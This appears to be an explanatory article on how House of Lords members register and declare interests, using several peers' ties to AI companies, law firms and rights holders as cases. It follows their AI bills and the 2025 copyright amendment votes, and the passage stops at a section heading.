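# AI industry links declared in the House of Lords Register of Lords' Interests

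## What peers must register and when they must declare it

The Register of Lords' Interests is the public list of the outside jobs, shareholdings, gifts, visits and other interests of members of the House of Lords, the unelected second chamber of the UK Parliament. Members, also known as peers, must keep their entries up to date, and anyone can search them online. In November 2026, UK Parliament's *Register of Interests* listed 815 members. For the peers most active on artificial intelligence, such as Lord Clement-Jones, Lord Holmes of Richmond, Baroness Kidron and Lord Tarassenko, the register is the main public source on their ties to companies and organisations with a stake in AI law. An entry is not evidence of wrongdoing.

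Those ties matter because any peer can table an amendment to a bill. Members of the Lords debate a bill's general purpose at second reading, examine it clause by clause in committee, return to unsettled points at report stage and tidy the text at third reading. If the Lords pass an amendment, it goes to the House of Commons, where the government can usually reverse it, though ministers often prefer to offer a concession. The Commons can override the Lords on most bills, but only after a delay of about a year. Peers can also introduce their own bills, called private member's bills, but these rarely become law without government support.

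### Outside jobs in a part-time House

Most peers receive no salary. Ministers and a few office-holders are paid, and the rest can claim a daily allowance when they attend. The House of Lords (2017) stated in an earlier edition of its Code of Conduct that membership is not employment and that most members' main work is outside Parliament. In a March 2025 debate, Baroness Manningham-Buller, then chair of the Conduct Committee, which oversees the Code, told the House that members "are not full-time" and have jobs and lives elsewhere (official record, republished by Parallel Parliament, 2025).

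The argument for this arrangement is that a revising chamber needs members who still work in the fields they debate. It came up again in February 2026, when the government repeated its commitment to ban most second jobs for members of the Commons. Westminster Brief's *Standards in Public Life* reproduces an exchange in which one peer asked for an assurance that no ban would apply to the Lords, a House that "relies so much on outside experience". The argument has some force for a subject like AI, since technical knowledge dates quickly and much of it is held within companies.

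One critic, Macartney (2026), counted more than 250 peers with paid directorships in *Lords on Boards*, with over 800 posts between them. Macartney, a political economist at the University of Birmingham, also compared the number of directorships peers held on appointment with the number they hold now, and found that it had risen in 92% of cases. He does not claim that the peerage caused the increase, and the comparison could hardly establish it, because people often collect board seats late in a career with or without a title. He leaves outright corruption aside as difficult to prove. He worries more that companies value a peer for early knowledge of where policy is heading, and that the public will come to see members as trading on their office.

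A narrower complaint concerns paid political advice. Transparency International UK (2026), an anti-corruption group, identified 128 peers in advisory roles that it considered a lobbying risk, almost one in six of the House. Its researchers searched the register for terms such as "strategic advice" and "public affairs" and counted every peer who matched, so the figure is based on job descriptions and doesn't show what the peers do in those roles. Neilan and Mian (2025), in *Public affairs firms employ 11 peers, despite industry code*, looked at peers employed by six firms that had signed a trade code against employing legislators to conduct public affairs. They found no suggestion that the 11 peers did such work or had broken parliamentary rules. The practice also has critics within the lobbying trade. In a March 2025 letter, the Chartered Institute of Public Relations asked peers to ban all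 paid political consultancy by members of the House (CIPR, 2025).

The House did not adopt such a ban. In February 2026, ministers said they would ask the Conduct Committee to consider whether the rules on peers and lobbying need reform, according to the Commons record on Parallel Parliament (2026). For now, peers may keep outside interests as long as they disclose them.

### The seven categories

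The current Code and its Guide, as quoted in Transparency International UK's *Proposed Changes to the Lords Code of Conduct* (2026), give new members one month from taking their seats to submit a completed registration form. The fourth edition of the Code (House of Lords, 2015) set the same limit for registering later changes to an entry.

Category 1, remunerated employment, includes directorships, consultancies, professional practice and book royalties. The older Guide, in UK Parliament's *Category 2*, required members to name the employer or other source of payment, the type of work and, where it was not obvious, the nature of the employer's or payer's business. Most entries give no figure for pay. Members need not register the clients of a firm they work for unless the firm is a personal service company (roughly, a company through which someone sells their own labour) or the member personally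 serves a foreign government, a body it controls or one of its officials. Lord Adebowale's entry for the coaching company Leadership in Mind therefore names three clients.

Category 2 covers shareholdings and has three parts. Part (a) lists companies that the member controls, whatever they are worth. Part (b) lists other holdings above £100,000, and a small early stake in an AI start-up can fall below that threshold. In September 2023 the Conduct Committee proposed doubling the threshold from £50,000, where it had stood since 2010 (Parallel Parliament, 2023). The committee's report also brought in substantial private equity investments and corporate debt, which now appear in part (c). One example is Lord Agnew of Oulton's interest in a Warburg Pincus fund.

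The remaining categories rarely bear on technology companies, with the exception of visits and hospitality:

- Category 3 is land and property. Typical entries are farms and rented flats.
- Category 4 is sponsorship, meaning outside support for a member's work. Lord Addington lists help from the communications officer of a rugby charity.
- Category 5 is overseas visits, with the dates and who paid.
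- Category 6 is gifts, benefits and hospitality. The threshold in the older Guide, in UK Parliament's *Category 8*, was £300. Ministers registered gifts received as ministers with the Cabinet Office, while opposition spokespeople used the Lords register like everyone else.
- Category 7 is for miscellaneous financial interests.

An interest stays on the register for a time after it ends. Lord Agnew's stake in Faculty, an AI company, ended on 31 March 2026, and his entry still listed it in November with that end date. The usual period appears to be a year, the same period the older Guide prescribed for gifts that a member registered late.

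Older copies of the register use different numbers from the current one. The House of Lords Conduct Committee published its *Review of the Code of Conduct* (2025) on 23 January 2025, the House agreed to it on 5 March, and the new rules took effect on 5 April. Officials converted existing entries automatically.

| Subject | Category before 5 April 2025 | Category now |
|---|---|---|
| Paid directorships | 1 | 1 |
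| Other paid employment | 2 | 1 |
| Significant control of a company | 3 | 2 |
| Shareholdings | 4 | 2 |
| Land and property | 5 | 3 |
| Sponsorship | 6 | 4 |
| Overseas visits | 7 | 5 |
| Gifts, benefits and hospitality | 8 | 6 |
| Miscellaneous financial interests | 9 | 7 |
| Non-financial interests | 10 | none |

Most of the changes are renumbering, but the last row shows a loss of information. The old rules, set out in UK Parliament's *Category 10*, required members to register unpaid directorships, seats on public bodies and university governing bodies, and offices in pressure groups, trade unions and voluntary organisations. Manningham-Buller's committee thought the burden was disproportionate to the small gain in transparency, and noted that several members had accidentally broken the rules. Peers no longer have to register unpaid seats on the board of an AI company or a campaign group.

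### Declaration and the relevance test

Besides listing an interest in the Register, a peer must also declare it when taking part in parliamentary business to which it is relevant. An interest is relevant if a reasonable member of the public might think it could influence what the peer says or does in Parliament. For declaration, this test applies to the particular matter under discussion, so a director of a software company would have to declare the directorship in a debate on data law but not in a debate on fisheries.

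Peers' own confidence that they are unbiased does not decide whether they must declare an interest, because the Code exists to reinforce public confidence as well as to guide members, as a speaker observed in an October 2024 debate (Parallel Parliament, 2024). The test is also rather loose. In *Speech in the House of Lords*, Skidelsky (2025) complained that the reasonable person was the only guidance and was "very vague". His complaint is fair in borderline cases. Many technology companies now use AI in some form, and it is unclear under the test how closely a company must be connected to the subject of a debate before a peer must declare shares in it.

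Peers must sometimes declare interests that they do not have to register. Most clients of a peer's firm do not appear on the register, for example, but the peer must declare them when they are relevant. Someone comparing speeches with the register alone would miss these clients.

Until 2025 members could declare an interest by referring the House to their interests "as set out in the register", so listeners had to look up the entry to learn what they were. Under the revised Code, members must name the financial interest itself. Lord Kennedy of Southwark, the government's Chief Whip in the Lords, reminded them of this in June 2025, when many were still using the old wording. He gave the example of a housing association's chief executive, who would have to state that post aloud when asking about social homes (Parallel Parliament, 2025).

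When a member tables a written question and declares an interest, the letter I appears in square brackets beside the question, and readers can view the interest on Parliament's website. Members declared interests on 97 written questions in 2025, according to an official answer in Parallel Parliament's *Written Questions* (2026). Select committees print declarations in an appendix to their reports. The appendix to UK Parliament's *Sixth Report* (2026), for example, records that members declared no interests for the meeting of 23 June and refers readers to the register for other interests.

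Members no longer have to register or declare unpaid interests, but they can still mention them. Lord Hamilton of Epsom welcomed the change but hoped that charity trustees would go on mentioning theirs, because doing so gives them more authority when they speak. Declarations often both show a member's expertise and alert listeners to a possible bias.

### What a peer with an interest may do

A peer who has declared an interest may speak, table amendments and vote. The Code requires members to resolve any conflict between their personal interest and the public interest "at once in favour of the public interest", but leaves them to do this themselves. It also sets two firm limits.

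The first is the ban on paid advocacy, which the Guide calls the exclusive benefit rule. Members must not use parliamentary means to seek an exclusive benefit for an outside organisation or person in which they have a financial interest, such as a salary or a shareholding. Parliamentary means include motions, amendments, votes, speeches, questions and committee work. Declaring the interest does not lift the ban. However, "exclusive" has a narrow meaning in the Guide. In its example, a member paid by a pharmaceutical company may not seek a benefit for that company alone, but may take part in proceedings on the pharmaceutical sector, health service spending on drugs or drug patents. By the same reasoning, a paid director of an AI company could move an amendment to loosen the rules for all AI developers, but not one drafted to benefit only that company.

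A member with a financial interest in a trade association, trade union or professional body may not seek an exclusive benefit for the body or the interest it represents, but may support a campaign the body favours if the benefits would extend significantly beyond its sector. Oddly, a member paid by one AI company therefore has more freedom to argue for the AI industry as a whole than a member paid by the industry's trade association.

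Transparency International UK wants to delete the word "exclusive", so that the ban would cover any financial or material benefit to the paying organisation. But its draft keeps the paragraph that lets a paid member take part in proceedings on the whole sector. These two positions are hard to reconcile, because a measure that helps a sector will generally help each company in it.

Members also must not accept payment or any other reward for providing parliamentary advice or services. They may hold a financial interest in a firm that lobbies Parliament for clients, but may not offer those clients parliamentary advice, directly or indirectly. This rule comes closest to addressing Macartney's worry about inside knowledge. It is also the hardest for outsiders to check, because the advice would be given in a company's office and would not appear in the parliamentary record.

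### From entry to declaration: Viscount Camrose

Viscount Camrose, a Conservative, was a junior minister responsible for AI and intellectual property from 7 March 2023 to 5 July 2024. According to UK Parliament's *Viscount Camrose*, he then covered the same subjects for the opposition as shadow minister for science, innovation and technology, from 1 September 2024 to 29 April 2026. The end date is the day he lost his hereditary seat, when a new Act removed the remaining hereditary members. The House of Lords Library lists him among those whose life peerages the government announced on 12 May. His new title is Lord Berry, though the House still uses the old one. He voted on the Armed Forces Bill on 20 October 2026, so he still sits. Parliament's page lists no later front-bench post, but in July he spoke for "these Benches" on telecommunications regulations, as an opposition spokesperson would.

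His register entry, as UK Parliament published it in August 2026, lists four paid roles at technology companies. He registered a non-executive directorship of Lumi, a provider of educational and recruitment technology, on 17 December 2024, and an advisory role at Conquer Technologies, a software engineering consultancy, on 25 March 2025. On 20 August 2025 he added the chairmanship of Aquapulse, a subsea monitoring and data analytics company, and an advisory role at Vortexia, a game developer. He was shadow technology minister on all these dates, though the work may have begun somewhat before he registered it. The entry now describes the Conquer role as advice on business development. An older copy, in Consolidate's *Viscount Camrose*, says only "Advisor".

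The two versions also show the effects of the 2025 reform. Camrose used to have three entries for one company, Tickle Hudson, as shareholder, controller and unpaid director. Only one remains, under category 2(a), amended on 5 April 2025. His unpaid seat on an advisory board at Royal Holloway is no longer listed. Two directorships connected with his family's investment office, previously listed as unpaid, reappeared in March 2026 under category 1, which implies that they are now paid.

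On 13 July 2026 the Lords discussed AI and employment, and Camrose said that the recruitment market had been "so badly damaged" by misapplied technology, according to Westminster Brief's *Viscount Camrose*. He is a director of Lumi, which sells recruitment technology. A reasonable member of the public might well think the directorship relevant, in which case he would have to declare it, and the form since April 2025 would be to name Lumi and his position there. The exclusive benefit rule would not have stopped him from speaking, because his remark did not seek an advantage for Lumi alone.

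Westminster Brief's archive displays only the opening lines of that contribution, which contain no declaration. Nor do the opening lines of his speeches on the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill on 1 and 7 September. The Conquer role is arguably relevant to that bill, though less plainly so, because the bill concerns the security of networks and information systems and the company is a general software consultancy. He could have made a declaration later in any of these contributions, or on an earlier day of the bill, so the opening lines do not establish that he failed to make one.

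## Paid advisers who wrote AI bills: Lord Holmes and Lord Clement-Jones

Lord Holmes of Richmond and Lord Clement-Jones have each introduced a bill on AI while advising organisations with a stake in the outcome. Holmes, a Conservative, proposed an AI regulator for the whole economy. Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat and solicitor, proposed controls on automated decisions by public authorities. The two have long been allies on AI. Clement-Jones chaired the Lords committee that studied it in 2017 and 2018, and UK Parliament's *Lord Holmes of Richmond* lists Holmes as a member.

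### Lord Holmes's advisory roles

Holmes often names his technology roles when he rises to speak, so the parliamentary record gives a rough chronology.

| Organisation | What it does | When he declared it |
|---|---|---|
| Circulor | Supply-chain traceability | Winter 2022–23 |
| Boston Limited | High-performance computing and AI infrastructure | November 2023 to May 2024 |
| LEMI Ltd | Not stated in his declaration | July 2024 |
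| Socially Recruited | "An AI business", in his words | March 2025 |
| Endava plc | Technology services for other businesses | July 2025 to June 2026 |
| The Crown Estate (technology advisory committee) | Manages land and seabed belonging to the Crown | July 2025 to June 2026 |
| Simmons & Simmons LLP | Law | November 2025 to June 2026 |
| Submer Technologies | Liquid cooling and other infrastructure for AI data centres | December 2025 to March 2026 |

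These are the dates of his speeches and committee appearances. Each role began earlier, and none of the declarations includes a start date or a fee. The earlier declarations may also be incomplete. In March 2025 Holmes declared his technology interests "not least as adviser to Socially Recruited", according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill [HL] Debate* (2025), so he may have had others. The following month, in a debate on digital property, he named Ecospend and Members Capital instead, as Westminster Brief's *Lord Holmes of Richmond* shows. On 5 June 2025 he asked about the government's AI plan and referred only to his interests "as set out in the register", wording he had used before. By 16 July he was naming Endava and the Crown Estate.

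Holmes's later roles are very probably paid. In March 2026 he declared Endava, the Crown Estate, Submer and Simmons & Simmons as interests set out in the register (Parallel Parliament, *AI Growth Lab*, 2026), and the register has had no category for unpaid posts since April 2025. He declared Boston, LEMI and Socially Recruited before that change, so the same reasoning does not apply to them.

Two of the roles are easier to date. TechMarketView's *Endava forms global advisory board amid AI Push* (2025) reported on 26 June 2025 that Endava had set up the board as it sought growth from AI, having twice cut its financial forecasts. Holmes declared his seat on it less than three weeks later, so he can hardly have held it for long. He still declared his role at Submer on 26 March 2026, but not on 4 June, when he opened a debate on AI regulation. Peers need only declare relevant interests, so the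 omission does not prove that the role had ended. But the debate was at least as relevant to Submer, a data-centre company, as the March question had been, so he most likely left in the spring.

Submer and Boston also do business with each other. Data Centre Magazine's *Submer* reports that Boston has agreed to help sell Submer's cooling systems, which use liquid instead of air to carry heat away from densely packed chips. Both companies stand to gain if more AI data centres are built in the UK, whatever rules apply to the models that run in them.

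### The Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill

Holmes introduced his bill on 22 November 2023, weeks after the government's AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. He declared his role at Boston that day and again at second and third reading. Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill [HL] Debate* includes his speech explaining the bill's nine clauses.

The bill would create an AI Authority, which Holmes described as a small body with a view across all existing regulators. It would assess whether those regulators, and laws such as those on consumer protection and product safety, could cope with AI, and identify any gaps. He gave the example of a job applicant whom software rejects at the shortlisting stage and who has no regulator to turn to. The bill would also give legal force to principles from the Conservative government's white paper and provide for sandboxes, in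 which companies test new products on real customers under supervision.

Other clauses would place duties on businesses. Each business would need an AI responsible officer to ensure that its use of AI was safe, ethical and unbiased, though in a small company this could be part of someone's job. Goods and services involving AI would carry labels. Digital Policy Alert's *Rejected UK Artificial Intelligence Regulation Bill including audit obligation* describes a further duty on any business that develops, deploys or uses AI to allow audits by accredited independent auditors. People training AI would have to record the third-party data they used, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Rejected UK Artificial Intelligence Regulation Bill including data transparency regulation*. Holmes told the House that they would report it to the Authority. Ministers could add offences and fines by regulation.

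Since the audit duty covers any business that uses AI, it would probably apply to every company Holmes has advised, and to Simmons & Simmons. The burden would vary widely. Endava, which had spent 18 months building AI into its operations, would need an officer, labels and audits. So would Socially Recruited, which would also have to keep records of its training data if it trained its own models. Boston and Submer supply equipment that others use to train models, so the data duty would hardly affect them unless they trained models themselves.

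IAPP's *Proposed UK AI regulation bill receives second reading in House of Lords* reported support for the bill from more than 20 members across the parties, although Baroness Stowell would not back it and Clement-Jones, a supporter, doubted the government would take it up. Nobody tabled an amendment, so the House skipped the committee stage and passed the bill on 10 May 2024. Lord Leong, for the Labour opposition, said a Labour government would "urgently introduce binding regulation". The session ended two weeks later, ahead of the general election, and the bill fell before the Commons had debated it.

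Holmes reintroduced the bill on 4 March 2025. Whittaker notes in *AI Regulations for the UK* that the text had not changed. This time it got no further than its first reading, the formal introduction, according to UK Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill [HL]* (2025), and it lapsed when the 2024–26 session ended in spring 2026.

The King's Speech that opened the next session contained no AI bill, and on 4 June 2026 Holmes used a short debate to ask the government for one (Parallel Parliament, 2026). The minister, Baroness Lloyd of Effra, replied that AI has a wide range of applications and that existing regulators, who understand their own sectors, should deal with most of it at the point of use. In January the government had asked 19 regulators for plans. Holmes asked what would happen in a field with no competent regulator, a gap his Authority was meant to find. In *The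 urgent need for UK AI legislation now*, Holmes also points out that ministers have accepted the need for new laws on frontier AI, copyright, chatbots and the proposed AI growth lab, a national sandbox.

Following the sector-by-sector approach, Lord Holmes has also tabled AI amendments to bills on other subjects. Westminster Brief's *Lord Holmes of Richmond* lists some amendments to the Social Housing Bill in June 2026 and to the Financial Services and Markets Bill in July. He declared his advisory roles during the committee stage of both bills.

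### Lord Clement-Jones: a law firm, a collecting society and Dubai

Clement-Jones has worked for the law firm DLA Piper since 1999. UK Parliament's *Lord Clement-Jones* lists him as co-chair of its global government relations practice until 2010, then as London managing partner, partner and, since 2018, consultant. Government relations means helping clients deal with governments. His register entry, reproduced in Consolidate's *Lord Clement-Jones*, describes him only as a consultant to a law firm and names no clients. In June 2026, however, he told the House that he advised DLA Piper "on AI policy and regulation". He had given the same description to a bill committee some years earlier.

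He registered a second role, as chair of the Authors' Licensing and Collecting Society (ALCS), on 18 March 2025. Consolidate classes the role as a directorship, and the register's directorships category then covered only paid ones. ALCS licenses writers' work and passes the money on to them. It is one of four owners of the Copyright Licensing Agency, which sells licences to copy text and images from books, journals and magazines.

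Serena Dederding, the agency's general counsel, told the Lords Communications and Digital Committee in December 2025 that the agency planned to launch a licence within the next year for training generative AI on text. It had consulted ALCS, which represents about 130,000 authors, in developing the licence (*Corrected oral evidence*, 2025). Proceeds from the agency's licences reach authors through bodies such as ALCS, so a law that pushed AI companies into buying licences would give ALCS more money to distribute. Holmes, who sits on the committee, declared four of his own roles that day, then opened the questioning and asked each witness to describe the state of the market.

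In November 2025 Clement-Jones declared both ALCS and DLA Piper when he pressed ministers for a bill to follow their talks on AI and copyright (Parallel Parliament, *Technology Adoption Review*, 2025). In the June 2026 debate he declared only DLA Piper, then cited 274 licensing agreements between content providers and AI developers as evidence that legal licensing is possible. He may have left ALCS by then, but if he still chaired it, that role was arguably relevant too.

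The third tie is Clement-Jones's visit to Dubai from 23 to 25 April 2025 for the Dubai AI Festival, where he took part in a "fireside chat about AI Regulation". The Dubai Centre for Artificial Intelligence and the Dubai Future Foundation paid for his flights and accommodation, and he registered the trip on 6 May. In 2019 the Dubai World Trade Centre paid for him to attend another AI conference in the United Arab Emirates.

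Lord Clement-Jones's older entries show that he was also a consultant to the Council of Europe's committee on AI and to the Big Innovation Centre, India, and that he chaired the advisory board of the Institute for Ethical AI in Education. All three roles ended in 2021. He did not notify the registrar that the two consultancies had ended until May 2022, so for some months the register listed two ties he no longer had.

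Lord Clement-Jones's Public Authority Algorithmic and Automated Decision-Making Systems Bill dates from September 2024. It concerns software that makes decisions about people, or helps officials make them, on matters such as benefits. Public authorities would have to complete an impact assessment of each system and meet transparency standards, so that people could learn that a machine had played a part in a decision about them. The bill would affect companies selling to public authorities indirectly, through what those customers asked for. Like Lord Holmes's bill, it did not become law.

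Clement-Jones is also the Liberal Democrats' technology spokesman in the Lords. *Lord Clement-Jones*, an undated profile by Aging Analytics, gives his brief as the digital economy. Some of what he says on AI is his party's position as well as his own, which makes his interests harder to interpret.

### From tie to position

Holmes has twice introduced a bill that would put audits and reporting duties on the kinds of company he advises, and he has kept asking for one. His record does not fit the simplest theory, that a peer who advises AI companies will want light rules for them.

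A second theory, which fits both men better, is that new regulation creates work for lawyers, since companies need advice on what the rules mean. Holmes and Clement-Jones both advise law firms. A version of this theory also covers technology companies. In the June 2026 debate Lord Young of Acton, who opposed a cross-sector regulator, argued that red tape favours established companies that can afford compliance departments over "scrappy upstarts". If he is right, a large company might privately welcome the rules it complains about. Together, however, these theories can explain any position a peer might take. For example, if Holmes had opposed regulation, his work for Endava would have explained that just as easily.

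Dates are more useful evidence, at least for Lord Holmes. The bill he introduced in 2025 had the same text as his 2023 bill, when the only company he named was Boston. He declared the Simmons & Simmons role two years after he first published the bill, so it is unlikely to have shaped the contents. Companies may instead have sought him out because he was already known for his views on AI law. However, the dates don't show whether a later role has affected which amendments he tables now, or how hard he pushes them.

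The dates are less helpful for Clement-Jones, because his work on AI and his consultancy at DLA Piper developed over the same period. He was at the firm long before he worked on AI, and the consultancy began in 2018, the year his select committee finished its work. The order is clearer for his other ties. He spoke for his party on the creative industries from 2015 to 2017, years before he chaired ALCS. He introduced his bill on automated decisions seven months before he flew to Dubai, and it is hard to see what his hosts would have gained from the bill.

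Support for more regulation is also so common in the House that an adviser's support needs no special explanation, which further weakens the inference. Three speakers in the June 2026 debate declared paid or business interests: Holmes, Clement-Jones and Lord Black of Brentwood, deputy chairman of the Telegraph Media Group. All three wanted more regulation. The Bishop of Hereford, Baroness Alexander of Cleveden and Lord Thomas of Cwmgiedd, a former Lord Chief Justice, declared no interest in the debate and also wanted more regulation, though Thomas would have preferred a single regulator.

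Of these ties, Clement-Jones's role as chair of ALCS comes closest to predicting a position. ALCS members gain if AI companies have to pay for text, so one would expect its chair to favour licensing, and Clement-Jones does. This doesn't show that the role caused his view, because a writers' society is unlikely to choose a chair who thinks AI companies should be able to use books for free.

Both men name their outside roles in their declarations but do not explain how they keep that work apart from their work in the House. Holmes has said more about who helped him with his bill. He told the Lords in 2024 that he had consulted industry, civil society and BCS, the professional body for computing, and had met 25 organisations representing creative workers. He quoted the head of one of them, the Alliance for Intellectual Property, in support of the clause on labelling and copyright. None of the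 groups he credited by name was a company he had declared as a client.

Clement-Jones drew a similar inference in November 2025, when he asked whether a failure to bring forward a bill would "demonstrate the influence of big tech" on the government. It would not, for much the same reasons. Ministers might hold back because they expect a bill to slow growth or prefer to wait for the copyright talks to finish, and either reason could lead to a decision that suits large technology companies. If a convenient outcome were enough to prove influence, Clement-Jones's own consultancy would also count against him.

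Better evidence would have to come from outside the register. For Holmes, it might be a draft clause that originated at one of the companies, or a change in his position soon after an appointment. An amendment that helped one client but did little for its competitors would also be telling, and might breach the exclusive benefit rule. For Clement-Jones, it would help to know which clients he advises, whether they had asked for any of the provisions he proposed, and whether his fee depended on how much regulatory work the firm won.

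All of this concerns influence on the peer, whereas Macartney worries that the company may learn about policy early. A peer could pass on such knowledge without changing a single vote. The Code forbids paid parliamentary advice, but advice on AI policy does not necessarily fall into that category. There is no sign that Clement-Jones has broken this rule, though only someone who had seen his advice could be certain.

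## Company directors, campaigners and rights holders: Lord Tarassenko, Baroness Kidron and others

Lord Tarassenko founded two AI companies and is a director of one of them. Baroness Kidron campaigns for children's rights online, holds fellowships at Oxford and controls a film company. Both are crossbenchers, who belong to no party group. They have worked together on public data, but in 2025 they took opposite sides on whether AI developers should have to disclose the copyright works they train on. Several peers with ties to newspapers, music or art spoke on Kidron's side.

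### Lord Tarassenko's posts and companies

The House of Lords Appointments Commission (2024), which selects non-party peers, announced Tarassenko's appointment in May 2024. It described him as one of the first people to apply machine learning to real-world problems, in the early 1990s. He also designed a system for monitoring critical-care patients. In 2008 it became the first machine learning system approved by the US medicines regulator, according to the University of Oxford's *Professor Lionel Tarassenko appointed as non political life peer*.

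In January 2026 he joined the Lords Communications and Digital Committee, which was finishing an inquiry into AI and copyright. An appendix to the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee's *AI, copyright and the creative industries* (2026), published on 6 March, lists the interests he declared:

- research professor in the Department of Engineering Science at Oxford
- non-executive director of LIO, formerly Oxehealth
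- machine learning adviser to Deep Medical
- member of the advisory board of Time Trace Labs
- senior adviser to the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science and AI

LIO began as an Oxford spin-out, a company set up to sell the results of university research. Its system is used mainly on mental health wards and measures patients' pulse and breathing with a camera, without touching them. Deep Medical's software predicts which patients are likely to miss a hospital appointment. The appendix does not describe Time Trace Labs, although it describes three of the four organisations Lord Holmes declared to the same inquiry.

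All five interests are posts, so they do not show whether Tarassenko owns shares in any of the companies. Founders of spin-outs often do, but the register would show only a controlling or large stake. He also did not mention shares when he declared his interests in the chamber on 12 May 2025. Bridgehead Communications' *Lord Tarassenko* reports that he spoke that day as "the founder of two AI spin-outs", the founder-director of Oxehealth and the author of three copyrighted books. The books, which the committee's list omits, gave him at least a small interest on the authors' side of the argument.

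A year earlier, Lord Tarassenko had told another committee that he had no relevant interests. His statement appears in the House of Lords Modern Slavery Act 2015 Committee's *Declaration of Interests* (2025). The document's heading is misleading, because the inquiry was plainly about space. Other members declared work on satellite data and a second home near a proposed space port. Tarassenko already had his Oxford post and his directorship, but relevance depends on the subject of the inquiry, and patient monitoring has little to do with space. Members can still judge similar interests differently. Lord Clement-Jones declared to the same inquiry that he chaired the council of Queen Mary University of London, while Tarassenko did not declare his engineering professorship.

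### His speeches on public data and sovereign AI

Tarassenko often argues that Britain depends too heavily on American technology companies. In the debate on Clement-Jones's bill on automated decisions, he pointed out that a model such as ChatGPT may answer the same question differently each time, and that its owner can withdraw the version a public authority relies on. He wanted the government to fund its own medium-sized models, possibly with universities or with UK companies willing to disclose their code, according to Parallel Parliament's *Data (Use and Access) Bill [HL]*. Oxford would be an obvious partner, as would many other universities. He declared no interest in that speech.

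In December 2024 Tarassenko added his name to Kidron's Amendment 211 to the government's Data (Use and Access) Bill. The amendment would have classed valuable public data, such as NHS records, as "sovereign data assets". Outside organisations would have needed a licence to use the data, and the fees would have gone to the government department responsible. He feared that NHS England would let OpenAI and Google adapt their models using patient data before ministers had settled the terms.

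This time he declared an interest, telling the House that he had worked for 15 years on algorithms to analyse NHS data and held an honorary contract with his local NHS trust, but he did not name Oxehealth. It is unclear whether the company would have gained from the amendment. Lord Freyberg, another supporter, noted that the text mentioned preferential access for organisations based in the UK, which would favour a British health company. But it might also have had to pay for data that researchers could already use with ethical approval.

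### Baroness Kidron's roles

Beeban Kidron directed films before she entered the House in 2012. She founded the 5Rights Foundation, which campaigns for children's rights in the digital world. Her website describes her as the foundation's honorary president and former chair, though UK Parliament's *Baroness Kidron* still lists her as chair. The table draws on a copy of her register entry from June 2026 in Consolidate's *Baroness Kidron*.

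| Field | Role | Paid? |
|---|---|---|
| Children and online safety | Chair, Digital Futures for Children, a research centre run by the London School of Economics and 5Rights | No |
| Children and online safety | Advisory board, Online Safety Act Network | No |
| Children and online safety | Lancet Psychiatry commission on problematic internet use | No |
| AI and computing | Senior fellow, Department of Computer Science, Oxford | Yes |
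| AI and computing | Advisory council, Institute for Ethics in AI, Oxford | No |
| AI and computing | Council on Extended Intelligence | No |
| University | Supernumerary fellow, Jesus College, Oxford | Yes |
| Film | Cross Street Films (Trading) Ltd | A company she controls |

Both of Kidron's paid posts are at Oxford, and her entry does not say how much she is paid. Her AI ethics role and her three roles concerning children are unpaid, so she has not had to register them since April 2025. *Behind closed doors* (Neilan and Riley, 2025) reports that members had registered 3,738 such interests before the rules changed. Kidron is open about her campaigning, which she describes on her own website.

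Cross Street Films has the clearest connection with copyright. Its entry lists work in film, television, theatre, content and research, and such a company could gain if AI developers had to pay for what they copy. Kidron also registered two tickets to the BRIT Awards on 1 March 2025, a gift from Sir Lucian Grainge, chief executive of Universal Music Group. The Lords had passed her copyright amendments five weeks earlier, and Universal had an obvious interest in them. But she had tabled her first copyright amendment in January 2024, to a different bill, so the tickets cannot be why she took up the cause.

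### What the copyright amendments required

Developers of generative AI train their models on huge quantities of text, images and music, much of it gathered from websites by programs called crawlers. UK law generally requires the copyright owner's permission to copy such material. An exception for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large collections of material, covers only non-commercial research. In December 2024 the government opened a consultation in which its preferred option at the time was to extend the exception to commercial developers unless the owner opted out.

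Kidron wanted developers to ask first. Her Amendments 204 to 206, debated the day after the consultation opened, would have placed three sets of duties on operators of crawlers and general-purpose AI models. Freyberg explained them to the committee, as Parallel Parliament records:

1. Operators would have to comply with UK copyright law throughout a model's development if they marketed it in the UK, even if they had trained it abroad.
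2. They would have to disclose who ran each crawler and for what purpose. They could not push a website down the search results because its owner had refused to let them copy it for AI.
3. They would have to disclose which web addresses they had copied from, when, and what type of data they had collected, in enough detail to identify individual works. They would also have to keep these records up to date and show them to rights holders on request.

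None of this would have set a price for copyright works, but the duty to disclose would have been worth money to anyone with work to license. Owners usually enforce copyright themselves, through the courts, and they cannot sue a developer without knowing that it copied their work. Lord Black of Brentwood, a Conservative, expected developers forced to name their sources to negotiate licences rather than face lawsuits.

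Ministers argued that the data bill was the wrong place to deal with unlicensed copying, which they did not defend, and that they needed time to analyse more than 11,500 consultation responses. The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee later recounted that AI founders, investors and some academics had called the amendments "a serious threat to the UK's potential to lead in AI". More than 400 people in the creative industries took the opposite view in a letter, arguing that disclosure would help both sides develop licensing.

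### Five votes and a bill without the duties

The Lords voted for a version of Kidron's proposals five times in 2025.

| Date | For | Against | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 January | 145 | 126 | 19 |
| 12 May | 272 | 125 | 147 |
| 19 May | 287 | 118 | 169 |
| 2 June | 242 | 116 | 126 |
| 4 June | 221 | 116 | 105 |

The Commons, where the government has a large majority, rejected the proposals each time. In May it relied on financial privilege, its right to refuse Lords amendments that affect public money. Westminster Brief reports that Black accused ministers of using procedure to dismiss the Lords' views, while the minister, Baroness Jones of Whitchurch, insisted that the Commons' primacy over public money was a matter of principle.

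Kidron also reduced her demands. She told the House on 2 June that the government had called her first scheme, which included enforcement, too comprehensive. She said she then offered one that followed the government's timetable and scope but still provided for regulations, and the government rejected it as too soon (Westminster Brief's *Data (Use and Access) Bill [HL]* (2025)).

In return, ministers promised her they would publish a report on AI and copyright, with an economic impact assessment, within nine months of the bill becoming law instead of twelve. The report would cover models trained overseas and how to enforce the rules. Ministers also agreed to report on progress after six months if the final documents were not ready.

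Lord Berkeley of Knighton made a last attempt on 11 June with an amendment requiring AI firms to state publicly which copyright works they used and how they obtained them, except for works they had licensed. The exemption would have rewarded firms for paying for licences. He argued that the amendment respected the Commons' control over spending because copyright owners would enforce it. The Lords nevertheless approved the bill without substantive provisions on AI developers' use of copyright works, according to the law firm Matheson's *UK’s Data (Use and Access) Bill Passes the Lords Despite AI Concerns*.

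### Rights holders on one side, an AI founder on the other

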